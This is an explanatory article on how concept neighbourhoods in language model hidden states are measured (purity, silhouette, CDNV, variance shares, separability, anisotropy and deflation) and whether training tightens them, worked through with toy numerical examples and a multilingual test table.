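# Concept neighbourhoods in language models: how they are measured and whether training tightens them

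## What is a concept neighbourhood inside a language model?

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word in a text. To do this, it turns every word into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as the position of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Words of the same kind are often close together in this space. For example, "sparrow" is close to "wren" and farther from "hammer". A concept neighbourhood is the region that contains the instances of one concept and the points nearest to them. Researchers measure these regions to try to infer what a model has learned. Whether training tightens them depends largely on which points are compared and what counts as training.

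### How a word becomes a vector

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of next-word prediction. After "so long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "wasn't" almost zero. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while the German "Trägheit" takes three in the book's example. The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine how it computes the probabilities from the text. Training runs the model over text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

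Now take the sentence "The sparrow landed on the fence", and suppose that "sparrow" is a single token. The first step is a lookup. The model holds one fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary, and the vector for "sparrow" is the same whatever the sentence. This vector then passes through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more of them according to an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). In each block an attention step forms a weighted sum of information from "sparrow" and the tokens before it, and adds the result to the vector. A feedforward step, which works on this one vector alone, then adds a further correction:

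hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feedforwardₗ

Here l counts the blocks, or layers. After the last one, the model converts the vector into probabilities for whatever follows "sparrow".

A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token, in its context, at one layer. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* examines LLaMA-7B, among other models. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers and its vectors have 4,096 entries, so one occurrence of "sparrow" produces 32 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. Outside researchers can read hidden states only in open-weight models, whose developers release the weights, and most work on concepts uses models with under ten billion parameters.

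Each token in these models can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the hidden state of "sparrow" in the example can contain information about "The" but not about the fence. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the problem with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The text so far doesn't settle whether "it" means the chicken or the road, and the vector may contain information about both. Anyone who wants a vector for "crane" the bird, rather than the machine, has to put the words that show the intended meaning before it.

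### Readouts: one vector per word

Comparing words requires one vector per word, but a model produces many for each word. The readout is the rule for deriving a single vector from them. Two studies that use different readouts are comparing different points, even if they claim to examine the same neighbourhood.

When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses the hidden state of the last piece, because earlier work located word-level meaning there. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) averages the hidden states of all the pieces. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) does the same, after comparing this average with the last token and the mean over the whole sentence on eight models with a range of prompts. It found the average over the word the most stable, which is a practical reason to use it but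 doesn't show that the word's meaning is located there.

Researchers usually represent a sentence of T tokens by its last hidden state, h_T, or by the mean of its hidden states, (h₁ + … + h_T)/T. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares the two. The model's next output depends on the last token's final vector, so any information a task needs from the sentence must have reached that vector, as *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) points out. The mean reflects an earlier stage of the processing.

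The text around the word also matters. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compares a word on its own, a word inside a fixed question ("What is the meaning of the word sparrow?"), and an average over 50 sentences from a web corpus. ICLR Blogposts found that in LLaMA-7B the vast majority of tokens get very long vectors in the middle layers when they come first in the input, so a readout from a bare word may reflect its position more than its meaning. *From Tokens to Thoughts* uses a template such as "This is a sparrow.", which avoids this problem and gives every word the same preceding text, but puts the words in a sentence people rarely write.

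### Instances, categories and three groupings

An instance is either a specific member of a concept, such as "sparrow" for BIRD, or one use of a word in a sentence. A category is a labelled set of instances that a researcher treats as one concept. A person compiles this set, and next-token training never supplies it to the model.

Jurafsky and Martin give the old distributional explanation for why the instances gather, which is that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. A model that must finish "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" can learn that all three are flowers. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tested this idea with invented words arranged in a tree of categories. The study gave two small models, Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, further training on sentences that left out the tree itself but in which members of a category shared properties. The models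 generalised properties along the hidden tree. When the study removed the shared properties, the models generalised no more readily within a category than across categories, which points to shared usage as the cause.

The word "concept" covers three different groupings in this literature:

- The uses of one word. Hu and colleagues collected 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words, and for them the cloud of 100 hidden states is the concept.
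- The different words of one category. For Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts, ANIMALS is a concept and a single animal is one of its instances.
- The categories under a more general concept, as BIRD and FISH stand under ANIMAL.

Training could pull all the uses of "sparrow" together without moving "sparrow" closer to "wren". It could also pull the bird words together while pushing the categories BIRD and FISH apart. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) splits the total variance of a model's hidden states exactly into differences among the contexts of one token, among the tokens of one category, and among categories. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, these account for 82.5%, 8.8% and 8.7% of the variance.

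The vectors behind those figures come from the position just before the token in question, where the model is about to predict it. Appapogu and colleagues also read their vectors before the concept word. The hidden state before "sparrow" differs from the hidden state at "sparrow", so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

### Two rulers

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, ‖x − y‖. Cosine similarity, x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), depends only on the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

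Euclidean distance and cosine similarity respond differently to changes in the space. Rotating the space affects neither. Doubling every vector doubles every Euclidean distance but leaves every cosine unchanged. Shifting all the vectors by the same amount preserves the distances but generally changes the cosines. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding 10 to every coordinate raises it above 0.99. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) examines which changes to the space leave each of many common measures unchanged.

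A high cosine between "sparrow" and "wren" may mean only that all hidden states in the model point roughly the same way. This anisotropy is common enough that *Meaning Contracts* (2026) assumes a few dominant directions obscure the semantic structure. With Euclidean distance, a few unusually long vectors, like those of the first tokens in LLaMA-7B, can hide the differences among all the rest.

### A direction or a region?

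The text above treats a concept as a cloud of points, but much of the field has thought of it as a direction. This idea became prominent with the word vectors of 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step led from male to female. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of their hidden states.

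*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form is hard to refute, because failing to find a direction for one feature doesn't rule out directions for others. Whether a linear test succeeds can also depend on how the researcher defines the feature. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear test distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

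One can get a direction for BIRD by subtracting the mean hidden state of non-birds from the mean hidden state of birds. Every word then has a score along that direction. The score doesn't capture where the birds lie in the other dimensions, how widely they spread, or how they are arranged relative to each other. This may matter little for a yes-or-no property such as whether a model refuses a request, and Appapogu and colleagues accept that one direction is often enough there. They doubt that it is enough for ANIMALS, which has many subcategories.

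They tested each candidate shape by drawing points from it, fully or partly replacing the model's hidden states with those points, and checking whether the resulting text was about the concept and covered its variety. Across six concepts and four models, affine subspaces, which are flat sheets that need not pass through the origin, produced such text more reliably than single directions or sheets through the origin. Most of the advantage came from the offset, which is the mean of the concept's instances. Much of the information was therefore in the position of the cloud of instances, which a single direction discards. No method consistently beat plain prompting, so the results rank the geometric descriptions against each other but don't show that any of them is the best way to control a model.

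Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, turn the region view into a statistical model. They describe a hidden state x in region k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the region's centre, the ten columns of Wₖ are the main ways in which points inside the region vary, and z is the point's position along them. They fitted such models to hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, 100 million at a time. Some regions came out narrow, with little in them besides the token "National" in varying contexts. Others covered a whole theme, such as films, and a broad concept like emotions spread over several neighbouring regions. The researcher has to choose the number of regions beforehand, and with 32,000 of them Gemma's were mostly narrow while Llama's stayed mostly broad. It would be a mistake to expect one concept to fill one region.

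The region view also misses differences between words that recur throughout the space, because it describes only regions and their centres. The step from "king" to "queen" recurs between "man" and "woman", and the difference between singular and plural is shared by words for birds, tools and countries. A direction represents this kind of repeated step.

### Before and after which training?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in very large amounts of general text, and it produces a base model. Developers may extend pretraining with more selective data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two such stages before the base model is complete, a midtraining stage aimed at skills such as mathematics and code and a stage that trains the model to handle longer text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on narrower data.

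Post-training is the developer's own series of such steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment, such as by direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the chosen response of a pair more probable than the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and rewards correct ones. The stages and their order vary between models. Among those in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 7B goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, Apertus 1.5 8B has reinforcement learning before DPO, and one variant of OLMo 3 7B skips SFT. In a direct weight edit, someone calculates a change to selected weights, typically to alter a single fact, and applies it without an ordinary training run.

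"After training" can therefore refer to any of four comparisons:

- An untrained model, with its random starting weights, against the trained one.
- An early checkpoint against a late one, a checkpoint being a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training. This requires developers to release the copies, as those of Olmo 3 did.
- A base model against its fine-tuned or post-trained version.
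- The original weights against the edited ones.

Order in a model's hidden states is not by itself evidence of learning, because the hidden states of an untrained network already reflect regularities in how often tokens occur in the text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state from a small number of learned directions, to Pythia-70M before and after training. The autoencoders accounted for about the same fraction of the variance in both.

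### Two meanings of "tighter"

Suppose the birds lie on average 2 units from their common centre (the spread), and that centre is 10 units from the centre of FISH (the gap). If training halves every coordinate, the spread falls to 1 and the gap to 5, but birds are no easier to tell from fish because the gap is still five times the spread. If the spread instead grows to 3 and the gap to 30, the birds have moved apart but the two categories are more distinct. If the spread falls to 1 and the gap to 3, the birds are closer together but harder to separate from the fish.

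A concept neighbourhood tightens when its members become closer together relative to their distance from other categories. A decrease in raw distances alone does not show this. The architecture gives some reason to care more about relative distance. In models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, a normalising step divides each vector by a measure of its size before every attention or feedforward step. Halving every vector at a layer therefore leaves the input to those steps practically unchanged, while moving the vectors for birds towards each other and away from those for fish generally changes it.

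## How can the tightness of a neighbourhood be measured?

A measure of tightness reduces the positions of many points to one number, and each measure discards something different on the way. The differences are easiest to see in an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose a model's hidden states had a single entry, so that every word sat on a line. "Sparrow", "trout" and "horse" are at 0, 2 and 4, and "hammer", "saw" and "drill" are at 5, 7 and 9. Training might then move the words in several ways:

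| | Animals | Tools | Change from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0, 2, 4 | 5, 7, 9 | – |
| State 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | every coordinate is half as large |
| State 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 | members move closer, and the centres stay at 2 and 7 |
| State 4 | 0, 4, 8 | 20, 24, 28 | members are twice as far apart, and the centres four times as far |

The distances here are Euclidean. Cosine similarity would be useless on a line, because any two positive numbers point the same way.

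### Cluster purity

To measure cluster purity, a researcher first groups the points with an algorithm that doesn't use their labels, usually k-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm starts with that many provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The goal is to minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their cluster centres. In state 1, the best split into two clusters falls between 4 and 5, where the sum is (4 + 0 + 4) + (4 + 0 + 4) = 16.

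The labels come in only afterwards. The researcher counts how many points carry the majority label of their cluster:

purity = (1/N) Σⱼ max_c |Cⱼ ∩ L_c|

Here N is the number of points, Cⱼ is the set of points in cluster j, and L_c is the set of points with label c. State 1 has a purity of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.0, the highest possible score, although "horse" is closer to "hammer" than to any animal. Cluster purity does not measure how wide the clusters are or how far apart they are, so it would still be 1.0 if the tools moved to 500.

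Purity also depends on the k-means run. Splitting state 1 between the points at 2 and 4 gives a sum of 16.75, slightly worse than 16, and k-means can stop there. The centres are then 1 and 6.25, and "horse" at 4 is nearer to 6.25, so no point changes cluster. Purity is 5/6, or 0.83. Researchers therefore repeat k-means from several random starts. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* compares the groupings from different starts with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, and reports an average of 0.76.

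The number of clusters matters even more, because purity tends to rise as clusters are added and reaches 1.0 when every point has its own cluster. Purity also can't fall below 0.9 if nine points in ten are animals. A purity score therefore means little without a null baseline.

### Neighbourhood purity

Neighbourhood purity needs no clustering algorithm. For each word, one finds the k nearest other words and takes the share with the same label, then averages over all words:

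P = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) |{ j ∈ Nₖ(i) : cⱼ = cᵢ }|

Nₖ(i) is the set of word i's k nearest neighbours, and cᵢ is word i's label. *Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?* (Golnari and Sanei, 2026) uses k = 8 and cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) on common words from eight categories, such as animals, tools and emotions.

With k = 1 in state 1, the nearest neighbour of "sparrow" is an animal. "Trout" is equally far from "sparrow" and "horse", which are both animals. But "horse" and "hammer" are each other's nearest neighbours. The other two tools have tools as their nearest neighbours. Four of the six words therefore have a nearest neighbour in their own category, so P = 4/6 = 0.67, whereas cluster purity was perfect for the same six points.

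The score depends on k. It is 0.83 at k = 2 and 0.56 at k = 3, mostly because each word's category has only two other members, so the best possible score at k = 3 is 0.67. Scores from two studies are comparable only if k and the category sizes match.

Golnari and Sanei also break the mixing down by pairs of categories. For animals and tools, they average the share of animals' neighbours that are tools and the share of tools' neighbours that are animals. This cross-neighbour rate is 1/3 in state 1. The rate is more useful than a single overall score for finding which two categories a model confuses.

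Neighbourhood purity depends only on which points are nearest, so distances can change greatly without affecting it. It also doesn't require a category to form a single cluster. Suppose "sparrow" and "wren" are at 0 and 1 on a line, "hammer" and "saw" at 50 and 51, and "trout" and "cod" at 100 and 101. Every word shares its label, ANIMAL or TOOL, with its nearest neighbour, so P = 1.0 at k = 1, but the animals form two clusters with the tools between them. Whether that counts as a tight ANIMAL neighbourhood depends on whether one is interested in animals as a whole or in birds and fish separately.

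### Silhouette

The silhouette compares distances directly. For word i, let aᵢ be its mean distance to the other members of its own category and bᵢ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other category. Then

sᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

This is close to 1 for a word deep inside a well-separated category, 0 for a word equally far from both, and negative for a word closer to the other category. For the animals in state 1:

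- "Sparrow" at 0 has a = (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and b = (5 + 7 + 9)/3 = 7, so s = 4/7 ≈ 0.57.
- "Trout" at 2 has a = 2 and b = (3 + 5 + 7)/3 = 5, so s = 0.60.
- "Horse" at 4 has a = 3 and b = (1 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3, so s = 0.

The tools have the same values, and the mean over all six words is about 0.39. No word in state 1 has that score. Four are well inside their category and two are exactly on the boundary, so the separate values are worth checking before quoting the mean.

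Golnari and Sanei also report a simpler, related measure, the ratio of the mean distance within categories to the mean distance between categories. In state 1 this ratio is 2.67/5 = 0.53. Because it pools all the pairs, it gives no score for a single word.

The silhouette penalises a category that is in pieces. In the arrangement with birds at one end and fish at the other, the animals average about −0.25, because each is far from half of its own category. The tools score 0.98, and the overall mean is 0.16. Compare this with state 1:

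| | Neighbourhood purity (k = 1) | Mean silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and fish at opposite ends | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| State 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

The two measures rank the arrangements in opposite orders, and they can also disagree on real language models. Golnari and Sanei had one language model propose small changes to another's weights. They accepted a change if, among other conditions, the gain in neighbourhood purity plus the gain in silhouette was large enough. When they used 16 categories instead of eight, purity on new words fell in five of six runs while the silhouette rose. They attribute this partly to the acceptance rule, which lets a gain in silhouette make up for a loss of purity. The same edits could therefore be reported as an improvement or as damage, depending on which score was used.

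### Class-distance normalized variance

The measures so far work with individual words. Class-distance normalized variance, or CDNV, replaces each category with a centre and a spread. For categories A and B with centres μ_A and μ_B,

CDNV(A, B) = (Var_A + Var_B) / (2 ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²)

where Var_A is the mean squared distance of A's members from μ_A. Lower values mean tighter categories. In state 1 each category has a variance of (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 8/3 and the centres are 5 apart, so

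CDNV = (8/3 + 8/3) / (2 × 25) ≈ 0.107

CDNV comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers use it to track neural collapse, the shrinking of each class towards a point. When collapse is complete, CDNV is 0. *Image2Point* (2021) applies it to models of three-dimensional shapes and calls it a measure of "clusterability". An older measure by Papyan and colleagues (2020) divides the spread within classes by the covariance of all the class centres. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) presents CDNV as an alternative that needs less computation, and *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) found that the two measures behave in much the same way on image data.

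CDNV does not measure the shape of a category. In the arrangement with the birds and fish at opposite ends, the animals and the tools both have their centre at 50.5. The gap between the centres is zero, so CDNV is undefined or infinite, even though the same points had perfect neighbourhood purity.

With more than two categories, researchers usually average the score over all pairs, and the closest pair can dominate. Suppose birds are centred at 0, fish at 2 and tools at 20, each with a variance of 1. The scores are 0.25 for birds and fish, 0.0025 for birds and tools, and 0.0031 for fish and tools. Their average of 0.085 comes almost entirely from birds and fish. If training moved those two centres slightly closer together, the average could get worse even if everything else improved.

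The exponent also matters. In the standard definition, the spread and the squared gap both have units of squared length, so the units cancel. A variant raises the gap to the fourth power, so the units don't cancel and the result changes with scale. State 4 is state 3 enlarged four times and shifted, yet the variant gives (2/3)/5⁴ ≈ 0.0011 for state 3 and (32/3)/20⁴ ≈ 0.00007 for state 4, which is sixteen times smaller. An earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* used the variant and reported a 145-fold improvement from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. A factor of 64 in that figure was only the squared ratio of the models' vector lengths (4,096 entries against 512). With the standard exponent, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

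### Splitting the variance

The between-category share is the fraction of the total variance that is due to differences between category centres. In state 1, the overall mean is 4.5 and each category centre is 2.5 away from it, so the variance between categories is 2.5² = 6.25. The variance within categories is 8/3 ≈ 2.67. The share is 6.25/(6.25 + 2.67) ≈ 0.70.

For two categories of equal size, this is CDNV in another form:

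share = 1 / (1 + 4 × CDNV)

Putting a CDNV of 0.107 into the formula gives a share of 0.70 again. For K equally large categories whose centres are all equally far apart, the 4 in the formula becomes 2K/(K − 1). Real categories aren't so regular, but the formula comes close for Pythia-70M. It gives a share of 0.089 for ten categories with a CDNV of 4.62, and *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* measured 0.087.

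The two measures diverge when some categories are much farther away than others. With birds at 0, fish at 2 and tools at 20, the between-category share is 0.99, because the distant tools account for most of the variance. The average CDNV is 0.085, mostly because birds and fish overlap. The share can therefore be high even when two categories nearly coincide.

The three-level split in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* also counts the variation among the uses of one word:

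total = Σ_c n_c σ_c² + Σ_c n_c ‖μ_c − m_k(c)‖² + Σₖ Nₖ ‖mₖ − μ_G‖²

Here n_c is how often token c occurs, μ_c is its mean, and σ_c² is its variance across contexts. Category k has mean mₖ and contains Nₖ occurrences, and μ_G is the overall mean. The three terms measure variation from context, token identity and category, in that order, and dividing each by the total gives its share.

Suppose each word in state 1 occurs twice, one unit to either side of its listed position. The context term is then 1, and the shares are 10% for context, 27% for identity and 63% for category. If the two uses are instead six units to either side, the context term is 36 and the shares become 80%, 6% and 14%. Each word's average position is the same in both cases, so a researcher who averages each word's uses before measuring gets a category share of 70% both times. One who keeps the uses separate gets 63% in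 the first case and 14% in the second. Published shares can differ by this much because of the readout alone.

The weights n_c also make frequent words count for more, so the result may largely describe words like "the". The formula also works for any labels, including arbitrary ones. The main analysis in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* takes its categories from k-means on the token means, a method designed to minimise the spread within groups. The resulting between-category share is therefore close to the largest that any labels could give for that number of groups. Categories compiled by a person, such as ANIMALS and TOOLS, would usually give a lower share. For this reason, the study repeats the analysis with parts of speech.

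### The size and shape of one cloud

Participation ratio and log-volume describe a single cloud of points without comparing it to another category. Both use the cloud's covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the cloud's main directions.

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

log-volume = Σ log max(λᵢ, ε)

The participation ratio estimates how many directions the cloud spreads in. A flat cloud with variances of 4 and 4 has a ratio of 8²/32 = 2. With variances of 4 and 1 the ratio is 25/17 ≈ 1.5, and with 4 and 0 it is 1. Enlarging the cloud evenly in all directions doesn't change the ratio. If the variances go from 4 and 4 to 100 and 4, the cloud becomes much larger but the ratio falls to 1.08. A falling ratio therefore means that the cloud is getting closer to a line, though it may also be spreading out. The ratio is always 1 for the line in the example.

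The ratio also depends on which points go into it. Golnari and Sanei compute it over words from all their categories together, so their result describes the whole vocabulary. *Meaning Contracts* computes it for 16 phrasings of one idea.

Log-volume does measure size. For the animals, it falls from ln(8/3) ≈ 0.98 in state 1 to ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41 in state 2. Halving every coordinate lowers it by ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for each dimension of the cloud. Halving the variance along the thinnest direction lowers log-volume as much as halving it along the widest, so noise in the thin directions can have a large effect.

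The floor ε in the formula is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when an eigenvalue is zero. Sixteen points span at most 15 dimensions, so at least one of their 16 eigenvalues is always zero. For the same reason, their participation ratio can't exceed 15, even though hidden states in the models that *Meaning Contracts* examines have between 2,048 and 3,072 entries. The study therefore compares clouds of 16 points only with other clouds of 16, and uses the participation ratio to rank them rather than to estimate their dimension.

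The study mainly compares phrases that become more specific ("report", "audit report", "environmental audit report") with phrases that only gain description ("written dated report"). Log-volume falls further for the phrases that become more specific, by an average of 1.8 to 2.6 depending on the model. If the logarithms are natural, a shrinkage of about 6–8% in each of 15 dimensions would produce this gap. The study calls this contraction into tighter neighbourhoods, but log-volume measures absolute size and can't show on its own whether the phrases also became easier to distinguish from phrases with other meanings.

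### The four states compared

In state 3, the variance of each category is 2/3 and the gap is 5, so CDNV is (2/3)/25 ≈ 0.027. In state 4, the variance is 32/3 and the gap is 20, so CDNV is (32/3)/400, which is also about 0.027. The between-category share is 6.25/6.92 in state 3 and 100/110.67 in state 4, both about 0.90. The silhouettes of the three animals are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.625 in both states, with a mean of about 0.73.

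| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between members | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| Log-volume of the animals | 0.98 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 2.37 |
| Cluster purity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neighbourhood purity (k = 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean silhouette | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CDNV | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Between-category share | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

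States 2 and 3 have the same distances between members, but only state 3 has a better silhouette and CDNV than state 1. State 4 improves on both measures as much as state 3 does, although its members are twice as far apart as in state 1. A fall in raw distance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a neighbourhood to tighten.

Cluster purity was already at its maximum in state 1, so it couldn't rise when the categories tightened in state 3. An unchanged score may therefore mean either that nothing changed or that the measure was already at its maximum.

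State 4 is the result of multiplying state 3 by 4 and then subtracting 4. Neither operation changes the scores in the last five rows when the distances are Euclidean, but the subtraction could change them with cosine distance, which Golnari and Sanei use for purity and silhouette.

### Linear separability is a different property

Two categories are linearly separable if some flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, has all the members of one category on one side and all the members of the other on the opposite side. A cut at 4.5 separates the categories in state 1, and similar cuts exist in the other three states, so this test gives the same result for a CDNV of 0.107 as for 0.027.

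Categories can be separable without being tight. Suppose three animals lie in a plane at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (200, 0), and three tools lie just above them at (0, 1), (100, 1) and (200, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the animals from the tools. But each animal's nearest neighbour is a tool, and vice versa, so neighbourhood purity at k = 1 is 0. The mean silhouette is about −0.33 and CDNV is about 6,700. Conversely, neighbourhood purity can be perfect when no single cut separates the categories, for example when birds and fish are at opposite ends of a line with the tools between them.

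Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, tested separability in 11 models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Mistral Small 3 with 24 billion. They ran scientific abstracts from six fields through each model and kept the hidden state of the last token at every layer. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. They set the penalty for errors so high that the algorithm would misclassify an abstract only if it found no perfect boundary. They counted a pair as separable if the boundary classified every abstract correctly.

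At their most separable layers, Mistral Small 3 and Llama 3.1-8B separated all 15 pairs, GPT-2 XL separated eight, and the two smallest GPT-2 models separated none. These counts exaggerate the difference between the models, because a pair can contain up to 40,000 abstracts and doesn't count as separated if even one is on the wrong side. Average accuracy in the smallest model was still 96.7%.

The number of separable pairs also closely follows the width of the hidden states: 15 pairs with 5,120 entries, 13 with 2,304, eight with 1,600, five with 1,280, and none with 1,024 or 768. Saglam and colleagues interpret this as wider models capturing more complex semantic structure. They may be right, but extra dimensions also make points easier to separate whatever the labels mean. In d dimensions, d + 1 points in general position are separable under any labelling. The study left out economics and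 quantitative finance because each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, which is less than the number of dimensions in some models. The remaining fields are well above that limit, although wider models can still find a boundary more easily. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much of the effect is due to width.

Another of their experiments resembles the example of the two parallel rows of animals and tools. They gave models the same benchmark questions with and without a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. The two sets of hidden states were separable more often than the scientific fields were, and Saglam and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads to "tighter clustering in hidden space". But the accuracy of a boundary between the sets can't establish that either is tighter. If the extra sentence moved every question's hidden state by about the same vector, the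 result would be two copies of one wide cloud, perfectly separable but no tighter than before. Their steering test fits this explanation, since adding the difference between the two sets' centres to the last token's hidden state made models answer step by step without the instruction.

The margin, which is the distance between the nearest animal and tool, would be more informative about tightness than the yes-or-no result. It is 1 in state 1, 3 in state 3 and 12 in state 4. Dividing it by the distance between the centres gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, which puts the states in the same order as the other relative scores. However, the margin depends on just two words, so one mislabelled word can ruin it.

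Separability is still the right test of whether a linear step can use a distinction. The last step of a language model is one example, a linear map from the final hidden state to scores for the next token.

### Which measure for which question

| Question | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Does an algorithm that never uses the labels recover the categories? | Cluster purity | Width of the clusters and the gaps between them |
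| Do a word's closest neighbours belong to its category? | Neighbourhood purity | Distances, and whether the category is in one piece |
| Which two categories mix? | Cross-neighbour rate | Distances |
| Is a word closer to its own category than to the next one? | Silhouette of that word | All categories except its own and the nearest other one |
| How wide are two categories compared with the gap between them? | CDNV | Shape of the categories, and individual words |
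| How much variation comes from context, word and category? | Three-level variance split | Which categories overlap |
| Has one cloud become smaller in absolute terms? | Log-volume | All other categories |
| Over how many directions does a cloud spread? | Participation ratio | Size of the cloud, and all other categories |
| Can a flat boundary tell two categories apart? | Linear separability | Spread, and the width of the gap |

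## When can such a measurement be trusted?

A high purity or silhouette score can arise for reasons unrelated to concepts. The neighbours of "sparrow" may be other uses of the same word, or k-means may have divided points with no real clusters into compact groups. Most of these problems can be addressed, usually by repeating the measurement on data that lack the structure being tested for.

### Hidden states that all point the same way

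Anisotropy is the best-known problem of this kind. Kawin Ethayarajh's 2019 comparison of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, the usual reference, found that the vectors of words in context occupy a narrow cone. Bounias and Ploux (2026), in *Geometry of Semantic Space*, give a strong example from CamemBERT, a French model. They computed one vector for each of several groups of words that often occur together in a French public consultation, such as "dance, opera, theatre", and the cosines between these vectors cluster around 0.9.

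Bounias and Ploux blame the large number of dimensions. That can't be the whole story, because two random directions in CamemBERT's 768 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. A shared offset explains the figure better. If every vector is the sum of one common vector m and an independent individual part of length s, the cosine between two of them is about

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²)

A cosine of 0.9 then means the common vector makes up 90% of the squared length. Centring removes the common vector by subtracting the mean of all the vectors.

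Centring isn't enough when a few directions have much more variance than the others. Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states, and the first coordinate depends on the language of a sentence and the second on its meaning:

| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| "hot" | (10, 1) | (−10, 1) |
| "cold" | (10, −1) | (−10, −1) |

The mean is already zero. The English sentences for "hot" and "cold" have a cosine of 99/101 ≈ 0.98, and the English and German sentences for "hot" have a cosine of −0.98. From these values, a researcher would conclude that the model ignores meaning. But without the first coordinate, the two sentences for "hot" have a cosine of 1, and "hot" and "cold" have a cosine of −1.

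Deflation does this for real data. It centres the vectors, finds the k directions of largest variance, and subtracts each vector's component along them:

X⁽⁻ᵏ⁾ = X̃ − (X̃Vₖ)Vₖᵀ

The rows of X̃ are the centred vectors, and the columns of Vₖ are the k directions. (This k has nothing to do with the number of neighbours.)

### A test in five languages

*Meaning Contracts* tried this on 1,200 sentences that express 40 meanings in English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. The meanings come from ten domains, and "hot" and "cold", for example, share one. Each meaning has six sentences per language. Two are close translations across the languages ("The object is hot"), and four express the meaning more freely ("You would burn yourself on it").

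The study sorted sentence pairs into seven kinds by meaning, domain and language, and averaged the cosine similarity within each kind. It counted a layer as ordered by meaning only if every same-meaning kind had a higher average than every same-domain kind, and every same-domain kind had a higher average than every different-domain kind. A layer that groups sentences by language fails this test. The table shows how many layers passed when the readout was the mean over tokens, and how often a search at the middle layer found a sentence's counterpart among 40 candidates in another language.

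| Model | Layers | Raw | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 10 | Search success, raw → deflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 33 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 18% → 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 24 | 23% → 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 37 | 0 | 17 | 28 | 28 | 35% → 73% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 17 | 22% → 33% |
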